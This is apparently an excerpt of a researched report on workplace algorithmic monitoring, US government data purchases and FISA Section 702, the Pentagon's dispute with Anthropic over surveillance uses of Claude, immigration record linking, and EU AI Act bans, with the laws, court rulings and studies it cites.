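Employers monitor staff for reasons such as measuring output, whereas schools and chatbot companies scan messages mainly to find people in danger. Employers also control the income of the people they monitor. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) explains that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the term "algorithmic management" for software that takes over managers' tasks of assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than a quarter of the managers worried that the tools did not protect workers' health well enough.

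### From records to pay and dismissal

Monitoring software on office computers can log keystrokes, mouse movements and websites, and take regular screenshots or webcam photos of the worker. Delivery companies track vans by satellite and film their drivers. Call centres analyse the pace and tone of agents' voices. Some vendors claim to recognise emotions from facial expressions, a practice the European Union now bans at work with few exceptions.

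An employer can turn these records into a score and attach consequences to it. Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram described several such schemes in The New York Times in 2022. One company paid a finance executive, Carol Kraemer, only for the time its software recorded her as active, which left out her work on paper and the time she spent mentoring colleagues. A hospice provider in Minnesota gave its chaplains points for each task. Attending a funeral earned more than visiting a dying patient, so chaplains had a reason to choose tasks by points.

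Scores can also determine who keeps a job. Documents The Verge published in 2019 described a system in Amazon's American warehouses that tracked each worker's pace and generated warnings and dismissals without input from a supervisor. Amazon replied that managers could override it. The company had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. On delivery platforms, a low score can mean less work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut couriers' access to shifts when they missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

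### Amazon's scanners in France

The system in Amazon's French warehouses is the best documented, because a regulator inspected it and a court reviewed the findings. Workers there scan each item with a handheld device as they shelve, pick or pack it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon used the scanners to monitor 43 quality indicators. Supervisors could see when a worker made each scan, how many items the worker had scanned in the past hour, and the worker's latest error and any interruption.

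The French data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in November 2019. On 27 December 2023 it fined the company €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It objected to three indicators in particular.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Why the court later accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while shelving items | It finds likely handling errors and does not force anyone to work faster |
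| "Idle time" | A scanner is inactive for more than ten minutes | It ignores shorter pauses and does not govern legal breaks |
| "Latency time" | Short gaps in scanning just before or after a scheduled break | It covers only a limited part of the day |

The CNIL argued that measuring interruptions so precisely could force workers to justify every pause. Amazon said it used idle-time data to investigate supply chain problems, not to control each movement. SecurityWeek reported that the company would nevertheless switch off the speed alert and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes.

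Amazon also appealed. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. But the judges agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. Amazon had not contested other breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly about its use of their data.

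The time limit matters more than it may seem. Suppose that on 2% of shifts something innocent, such as a jammed conveyor, leaves a scanner idle for more than ten minutes. For someone who works 22 shifts in a month, the chance that the file contains at least one such flag is

1 − 0.98²² ≈ 36%.

If Amazon kept the data for one week of five shifts, the chance would be about 10%. Shorter storage therefore protects workers from having to explain old interruptions they may no longer remember, but a supervisor can still enforce a demanding target with the same day's data. The case establishes only what Amazon recorded and whether that was legal, not how the monitoring affected workers' health.

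### Effects on stress, satisfaction and performance

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is the best starting point for health effects. This meta-analysis pools results from 70 samples in 63 studies and expresses each as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | All studies | Field studies | Laboratory studies |
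|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Misconduct at work | 11 | 0.09 | Not compared | Not compared |

The average effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that the average monitored worker was more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

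The correlation between monitoring and stress varies widely between settings. Siegel and his co-authors estimated that the true correlation has an average of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitored people are less stressed than others in about a quarter of settings, and the correlation exceeds 0.29 in about one setting in six.

Siegel and his co-authors think that laboratory studies probably underestimate the harm. In one of them, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is a poor imitation of a job that someone needs. Most field studies may instead overestimate the harm, because they compare workers who are already monitored with others who are not, and employers may monitor the most pressured jobs most closely. Call centres, where many of these studies took place, are also stressful for other reasons. The laboratory figure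 of zero may therefore be too low and the field figure of 0.16 too high.

How employers use the data seems to matter more than the recording itself. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it did not. With feedback, the average monitored worker would be more stressed than about 71% of unmonitored workers. The correlation with job satisfaction was also much more negative with feedback (−0.31 compared with −0.10). Performance targets seemed to reduce job satisfaction too (−0.25 compared with −0.08), although they had no clear effect on stress. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the workplaces may explain part of the gap.

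The evidence only partly supports employers' common claim that monitoring is more acceptable if they explain it and use it to help staff improve. Siegel's team found too few studies of monitoring for employees' own development to test its effect on stress or satisfaction, and the differences between the other purposes were too uncertain to interpret. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. The 2022 journal version, which pooled 94 samples with about 23,000 people, found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that it raised stress whatever form it took. Openness may therefore make workers resent monitoring less without making it less stressful.

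Giving workers some control over monitoring may help, though few employers do so. In a 1996 laboratory experiment with 108 participants, Jeffrey Stanton and Janet Barnes-Farrell let some people delay or block the monitoring of their computer work. These people felt more in control and performed better than those who could not.

Neither meta-analysis measured suicidal thoughts. The stress measures in Siegel's analysis included burnout, exhaustion and pulse rate, none of which shows whether someone wishes to be dead. A 2018 review by Allison Milner and colleagues found that people with stressful working conditions were more likely to have suicidal thoughts, but it did not isolate the effect of monitoring, and the link may arise partly because unhappy people judge their jobs more harshly.

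The clearest legal finding about suicide and management pressure comes from a 2019 French case, in which a court convicted former executives of France Télécom of harassment over a plan to push 22,000 employees out of the company. The judges examined the cases of 39 employees, 19 of whom had died by suicide, but did not convict the executives of causing the deaths. The case supports the idea that an employer's policies can drive people to despair, though the plan did not depend on monitoring software.

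### Employers' reasons for monitoring

Employers say they monitor to raise output, prevent theft, protect staff and measure everyone fairly. The average effect on output is close to zero (−0.01), but it varies between settings. With a standard deviation of 0.10, output would be higher under monitoring in almost half of settings and lower in the rest.

Monitoring by software seems to work best when it measures something specific that workers can easily change. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target. Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing employees changed their behaviour rather than because the restaurants replaced them. The software probably also helped honest waiters, who earned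 more in tips.

Across the studies in the meta-analysis, however, monitored workers reported slightly more misconduct, such as wasting time or company resources. Some may see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. Employers may also be more likely to monitor workplaces where misconduct is already a problem, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

Evidence on safety is similarly mixed. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski studied two American haulage companies that put video recorders in their lorries and had managers coach drivers about risky incidents. The rate of these incidents fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. But Alex Scott and colleagues found that after the United States required lorries to carry devices that automatically log driving hours, drivers obeyed the limits on hours more closely but did not have fewer accidents. Drivers at small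 companies also committed more unsafe driving offences, probably because they were trying to cover the same distance in less time.

A US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, had linked injuries to the speed of work and found that injury risk fell when the company paused disciplining workers who missed speed targets. According to the committee, Amazon declined to make the pause permanent. Amazon said that the study's analysis was flawed and that a later review had not confirmed it.

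The best argument for monitoring workers by software is fairness, since software does not favour a manager's friends. But it can still treat workers unfairly if it counts the wrong things. The finance executive's software applied the same rule to everyone but undervalued people who thought on paper. Schlund and Zitek's experiments suggest that workers may also resent being monitored by software more than by a person.

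### Losing work without a human decision

The most serious documented harm is sudden loss of income, which can happen to app-based drivers and couriers when a platform deactivates their account. In a Human Rights Watch survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, published in 2025, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The true share of mistaken deactivations could be higher, because some innocent workers may never have managed to appeal, or lower, because the survey was small and workers with a grievance may have been keener to answer. Workers also cannot always tell whether software or a person made the decision.

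Fear of a low score can endanger workers even if they keep their accounts. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch researchers they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. Uber had automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the regulator objected that no humans were involved. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber, which plans to appeal, called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews, according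 to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The fine shows that European law already restricted fully automated dismissals. But the fine came four to eight years after the events, and a driver who cannot pay the rent needs an answer within days.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted more specific rules in 2024. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, companies that organise work through apps may not use automated monitoring or decision systems to:

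- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect data while the person is not working or offering to work;
- predict whether someone will exercise a basic right, such as joining a union;
- infer such things as ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, health or sexual orientation;
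- identify a worker by comparing biometric data, such as a face, with a database.

These bans protect self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. For employees, the directive adds that automated systems must not put undue pressure on them or endanger their physical or mental health.

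Requiring a human decision does little good if the human approves whatever the software proposes, as the tired officials in Xinjiang did. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to give reviewers the training and authority to overrule the software, and by forbidding platforms to punish them for doing so. Whether this works will depend on how many cases each reviewer handles, which the directive does not limit.

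Most workers cannot yet rely on these rules. Governments had to write them into national law by 2 December 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the change to weaken existing labour laws.

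The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in writing a directive into national law, but until they do, a worker normally cannot enforce it against a private company. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The directive on platform work would not have covered Amazon's warehouse scanners in France even if it had been in force, because the staff there do not work through platforms.

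### A vetoed bill in California

California came close to passing a broader law, Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have applied to ordinary employers as well as platforms. The bill would have required them to tell workers in advance about software used for decisions about jobs, and barred them from relying on it alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relied mainly on the software, a person would have had to review its output and look at other evidence.

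The state legislature passed the bill in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. He accepted that such software could harm workers, but objected that the bill would have required businesses to give notice of even harmless tools instead of targeting specific abuses. He also pointed to new state privacy rules. From January 2027, these will require larger companies to tell workers when software replaces human judgement in employment decisions, and in many cases to let them opt out or appeal to a person.

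Newsom's objection is partly reasonable, since workers would learn little from a notice about every scheduling program. But the bill would also have banned dismissal by software alone, the kind of decision for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber, and he could have supported that ban separately.

Narrower American laws have done better. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and has forbidden quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it does not have fixed quotas. These laws regulate quotas, unlike the French case over the scanners, so they can limit the pressure on workers even where the monitoring is legal.

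## United States: bought data, warrantless searches and the dispute over AI mass surveillance

American agencies can get personal data in two ways without a warrant, the judge's approval that police normally need for a search. They buy data about people's movements, browsing and contacts from data brokers, companies that collect personal data from many sources and sell it. They also search communications that the government intercepted under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 surveillance targets foreigners abroad, but it also collects their messages to and from Americans.

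### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that agencies read these rulings as covering only records the government compels companies to produce, so they don't seek a warrant when they buy similar records from brokers.

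The data usually comes from ordinary apps. When someone lets a weather app read their phone's location, for example, advertising code in the app can pass the coordinates to a broker, along with an identifying number for the phone. The broker combines data from many apps and sells access to it. The records don't include names, but a phone usually spends most nights at its owner's home, which can reveal who the owner is.

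The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not said how much. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that the US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had let its staff search the location data of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* urges Congress to ask for the figures since then.

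The clearest evidence of misuse is a 2023 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, which found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following its privacy rules, and that an employee had used the data to track coworkers.

Officials argue that it would be odd to forbid the government to buy data that any advertiser or foreign spy can buy. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people or put them on a watchlist, which is why the Fourth Amendment bars it from unreasonable searches.

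### What Section 702 collects

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after revelations that agencies had spied on civil rights activists and anti-war protesters. Under the original law, the government needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for each person it targets inside the United States. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which covers foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies and cables. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time and does not review individual targets.

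If a targeted person in another country exchanges emails with someone in Ohio, the government collects both sides of the conversation. Analysts can then search the stored messages using a name, phone number or email address, including an American's. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has allowed the government to evade privacy protections and spy on Americans.

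The FBI's record supports part of this criticism. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. The bureau tightened its rules, and Congress tightened them further in 2024. FBI searches for Americans fell 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the annual transparency report of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 2025 figure was still 35% higher than the year before, according to Briefly's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*.

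The government has a strong case that the programme helps against foreign threats. Officials credit it with helping to stop terrorist attacks, including a plot against a Taylor Swift concert in 2024, and with catching spies. Klein (2026), a former chairman of the government's privacy oversight board, told the Senate that nearly 20 years of lawful use had brought "incalculable benefit". Most of the supporting cases are secret, so outsiders depend on examples that officials choose to release. Those examples mostly justify collecting foreigners' messages, which few reformers want to stop, and are less useful for deciding whether searches for Americans should need a judge's approval.

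Section 702 is one of the few surveillance powers with an expiry date, and Goitein (2026) told the Senate that this gave Congress a rare chance to reform it. The power was due to end in April 2026, but the Senate rejected a three-year renewal and Congress agreed only on a short extension. A last attempt to extend it in June met with anger over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, the first time Congress had let it expire.

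Collection did not stop, because the agencies can keep working under the court's existing certifications, which remain valid until March 2027, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* explains. In November, Senator Mike Rounds said that supporters planned to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

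### When software reads the whole database

The rules on Section 702 data apply mainly to a "query", which the law defines as using one or more terms to retrieve information. An analyst must have a foreign intelligence reason for a query and be able to justify it before seeing any results. Focusing on queries made sense when people could learn little from a database without searching it.

In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures so that "processing" does not count as a query. Processing includes anything a machine does to identify, label or organise the messages, as long as it does not show them to a person or use them for an investigation. The court approved the change, and in 2024 it approved a CIA system that automatically analyses messages as they arrive. It reasoned that privacy suffers only when someone retrieves or uses the information. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a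 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, defends this view and suggests that the classified tools resemble a search engine built on a language model.

The court also saw a danger in full automation, such as an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without anyone having read the messages, and it treated such uses as queries. So agencies cannot legally avoid the rules just by having a model do the analyst's work. Restore the Fourth, a civil liberties group, worries in *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* that agencies could replace logged searches with prompts, but under the court's reading, a prompt that returns messages to an analyst is still a query.

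A narrower gap remains in the extra safeguards for Americans, which apply when the search term identifies an American. The official counts record such terms. Suppose an analyst asks a model to find everyone in the database who seems sympathetic to a foreign protest movement. The analyst would need a foreign intelligence purpose, but because the prompt names nobody, it might not trigger the safeguards, even if it returned a list of 5,000 Americans. The FBI's 94% fall in searches would not reflect such a request, because the official count would not include it.

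Something similar has already happened with simpler software. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2025 that FBI staff had used a filter in one search tool to pick out targets' communications with particular Americans, and that the bureau had not logged these lookups as searches.

Data that agencies buy is less protected because no court reviews how they analyse it. A 2024 policy for intelligence agencies lets each agency decide whether a dataset is sensitive, and does not automatically treat location data as sensitive. Cost offers little protection either. Researchers have paid roughly $3 a person for web profiles, and at that price $30 million would cover ten million people.

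An analyst could ask, for example, who is likely to join a protest against immigration raids, according to Just Security. The answers could be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. One study found that five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. An analyst may also fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. People named in the answers may then face extra questioning at the border or a watchlist placement that is almost impossible to challenge.

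### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

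The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed, most of it undisputed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

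Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI. His example was bought data, which AI can combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

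According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Both men could have been right if they meant different things by surveillance. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web browsing. The government does not count buying such data as mass surveillance. The Times also reported that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under FISA, so its refusal would still have left Americans' messages in the Section 702 database open to analysis.

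On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
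| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |
| Main reason | The government was punishing the company for its public criticism | Weighing the risks of new technology is the defence secretary's job |
| Next step | An expected government appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

The judges disagreed mainly about how far to trust the government. The California court found the evidence "slim". The government had conceded that Anthropic cannot access its models once they are running in a national security system, which left only the claim that officials could not trust the company. In Washington, the majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation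 "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The government says the two designations are separate actions, so the California ruling does not cancel the second, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The second designation therefore still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case because it has overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

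Neither court had to decide whether analysing bought data about millions of Americans is legal. The appeals court did say in its April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation. A final victory for Anthropic would protect a company that refuses such work, but it would not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

### Linked records in immigration enforcement

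Immigration agencies already use linked records to find and arrest people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the software company Palantir, to connect government and commercial records and reveal links between people. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a new system to help choose whom to arrest and to track who leaves the country. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described ELITE, another Palantir tool, which shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely the address is to be current; a wrong address could send armed officers to another family's home.

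Some of the addresses came from the health department, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A group of states sued after the department began sharing Medicaid data with immigration officials in 2025. A federal judge blocked the use of those states' data that August, but in December he allowed officials to use basic details such as addresses. ICE also asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 before another judge halted the sharing in November 2025. Many of these people had given the government their details to see a doctor or pay tax.

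The best evidence on how such linking affects health comes from an earlier programme, Secure Communities. Until 2008, immigration officers found most deportable people in local jails by interviewing prisoners, which took time and staff. Under the programme, the government automatically checked the fingerprints of everyone booked into a participating jail against immigration records. Counties joined at different times over about four years, so researchers could compare people in counties that had joined with similar people in counties that had not.

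Julia Shu-Huah Wang and Neeraj Kaushal used this method on national health surveys and found that Secure Communities raised the share of Latino immigrants in mental distress by 2.2 percentage points, or about 15% of the previous level. Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang found that the program made Hispanic citizens less likely to use food stamps or sign up for health insurance. The government could not deport these citizens, but they probably feared exposing relatives. Tara Watson had earlier found that stricter enforcement reduced Medicaid enrolment among immigrants' children, even when the children were citizens.

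These are some of the strongest studies of any system of linked records, because they compare places and dates instead of relying on volunteers. But Secure Communities also led to many deportations, so the distress could come from losing a neighbour or parent as much as from knowing that the government was checking fingerprints.

Fear has since become more common. In surveys by the health research organisation KFF, the share of immigrant adults who worried that the government might detain or deport them or a relative rose from 26% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. Raids, speeches and news reports all contributed, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the fear comes from data sharing.

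Kathleen Roche and colleagues studied suicidal thoughts in 547 Latino adolescents near Atlanta. Among those who had a family member detained or deported in the previous year, 28% later reported such thoughts, compared with 16% of the others. The affected families may have had other troubles, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for several of these. The study covers detention and deportation regardless of how the authorities found the person. If linked records make arrests easier, they probably spread this harm to more families, but nobody has compared families found through such records with those found in other ways.

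A 2017 study suggests that the threat of deportation matters more than the government's record of a person. Since 2012 the federal programme Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals had protected from deportation some people who came to the country as children. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues compared children whose mothers were born just before and just after the programme's cut-off date. Among children whose mothers qualified, diagnoses of adjustment and anxiety disorders fell by more than half. The mothers had to give the government their names and addresses to apply, but officials had said that they would generally not use this information to deport them.

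### A warrant for searches

Reformers have long wanted agencies to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages in the Section 702 database. A House amendment to require one failed in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Under one bipartisan proposal, analysts could still search for an American's name and learn whether anything came up, but would need a court order to read the messages, except in emergencies.

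A warrant requirement would probably be a small burden on the FBI. The government has said that staff read messages after fewer than 2% of searches for Americans. If that still holds, the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have required at most about 150 warrants. The share may have risen, because the FBI now makes fewer pointless searches.

The government's better objection is that a warrant requires probable cause, and early in an investigation officials may want to search because they do not yet know whether an American is a spy, a victim or a bystander. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires a warrant for such searches. One judge held that it does, but her opinion "stands alone", according to Lawfare. Another Lawfare article argues that Congress could involve the surveillance court without requiring a full warrant, which might answer much of the government's objection.

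A warrant rule that covers only searches by name would not apply when an analyst asks an AI model to find everyone who fits a description. Congress could instead require a judge's approval before an agency reads any American's messages, whatever the search term. Agencies would often not know whether an unnamed person is American, so they would need a working rule for doubtful cases.

### Closing the broker loophole and disclosing purchases

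The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. Similar proposals are still before Congress. Montana passed its own version for state and local authorities in 2025.

This is probably the most useful single reform, because it would cut off data before anyone could analyse it and remove the incentive to use a broker to avoid a judge. But private investigators, stalkers and foreign governments could still buy the same records, and the bill would not cover public posts, which were all the researchers needed to identify the Hacker News users. Reducing the supply of data would help against these other buyers too. California now lets residents ask all registered brokers to delete their data with a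 single request, though this only helps people who know about the service.

Congress could require disclosure more easily than a ban. At a minimum, agencies would publish which datasets they buy, how many Americans each covers and how often staff search it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure of five searches suggests that such disclosure need not endanger its sources. Disclosure would not stop an agency from doing something harmful but legal, but it would help people challenge a purchase in court. The Dutch judges, for example, could assess SyRI only from what the government had revealed about it. The figures should also count the people whose records software analysed, since one prompt can cover millions.

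### Privacy Act reform

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main federal limit on agencies sharing records about individuals. It generally requires a person's consent, but agencies can share records without it by declaring the sharing a "routine use" compatible with the reason for collecting the data. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. A bill from Senate Democrats that year would have tightened the routine-use exception.

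The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so narrowing the exception would do little for most of the people ICE is looking for. It also offers almost nothing to people whose main injury is distress, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that it allows damages for financial loss but not for mental suffering. The plaintiff in that case, a pilot named Stanmore Cooper, said he suffered severe emotional distress after the aviation authorities learned his HIV status from his social security file during a joint investigation. Congress could allow damages for distress with a one-sentence amendment, which would give people harmed by linked records a reason to sue.

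A 1988 amendment is a better model. It requires agencies to verify a computer match and give the person a chance to respond before cutting federal benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no such rule. Extending the requirement to immigration arrests would not stop agencies from linking records, but it might prevent some visits to the wrong address.

### Local limits on cameras

Local governments have the most power over cameras, because they buy many of them. Police in thousands of American communities use number-plate readers from Flock Safety and can let other forces search their records. In 2025, 404 Media reported that local officers had searched this network for immigration authorities. An Illinois audit later that year found that Flock had given federal border officers access to the state's data, which Illinois law forbids. Flock then paused its work with federal agencies, and several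 cities ended their contracts.

Police in New Hampshire must delete a number-plate record within three minutes unless it matches a list of wanted vehicles. They can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they cannot look up where somebody drove last month or which cars were near a murder the day before. Not being able to trace cars near a recent murder is a real loss, so other places might reasonably choose to keep records for a few days. Retention limits are harder to evade than sharing rules, because police cannot share a record they have deleted. But they do not apply to a neighbouring town's cameras or to location data from a broker.

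### Limits set by suppliers

AI companies' own restrictions are the weakest of these limits. The California court found that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its terms on military users or directly see what they do with Claude. The company might therefore never have known if the Pentagon had signed those terms and then broken them.

When one company refuses a contract, others can still do the work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI's contract from March forbids "intentionally" using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. On paper, this addresses the practice at the centre of the Anthropic dispute. But for Americans' private information, the contract bars only "unconstrained"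 monitoring, a term it does not define, and an agency could describe tracking that sweeps in Americans as incidental. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) raises further doubts about the agreement.

Suppliers' limits can still delay surveillance and draw public attention to it. Anthropic's refusal put the purchase of Americans' data on front pages, and ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the appeals court why such advocacy for limits on domestic surveillance matters. The designation also showed other companies that they might lose all their government business over a contract term, which gives them a strong reason to accept vague wording. Congress could remove that pressure by putting the limits into law for every supplier.

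## The European Union's bans on certain AI surveillance

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union (EU) has passed legal limits on AI surveillance that apply to every supplier. Its AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk, and Article 5 bans those that lawmakers considered unacceptable. The European Commission first proposed four bans. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the final law contained more, and EU advisory bodies and campaign groups such as Access Now played an important role in the process. Eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and six of them concern surveillance.

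The lawmakers' reasoning was partly psychological. They warn in the Act's preamble that live facial recognition by the police can make people feel they are under constant surveillance and discourage them from joining demonstrations. Penney and Stoycheff tried to measure this chilling effect.

### What each ban covers

Social scoring means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits. The Act forbids it, for companies as well as governments, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The Act lists no exceptions to this ban. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant data such as ethnic origin. A model like the one in the Dutch childcare affair,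 which used nationality, might therefore be illegal today. A lender can still score applicants on whether they repaid earlier loans, because the data and the decision belong to the same context.

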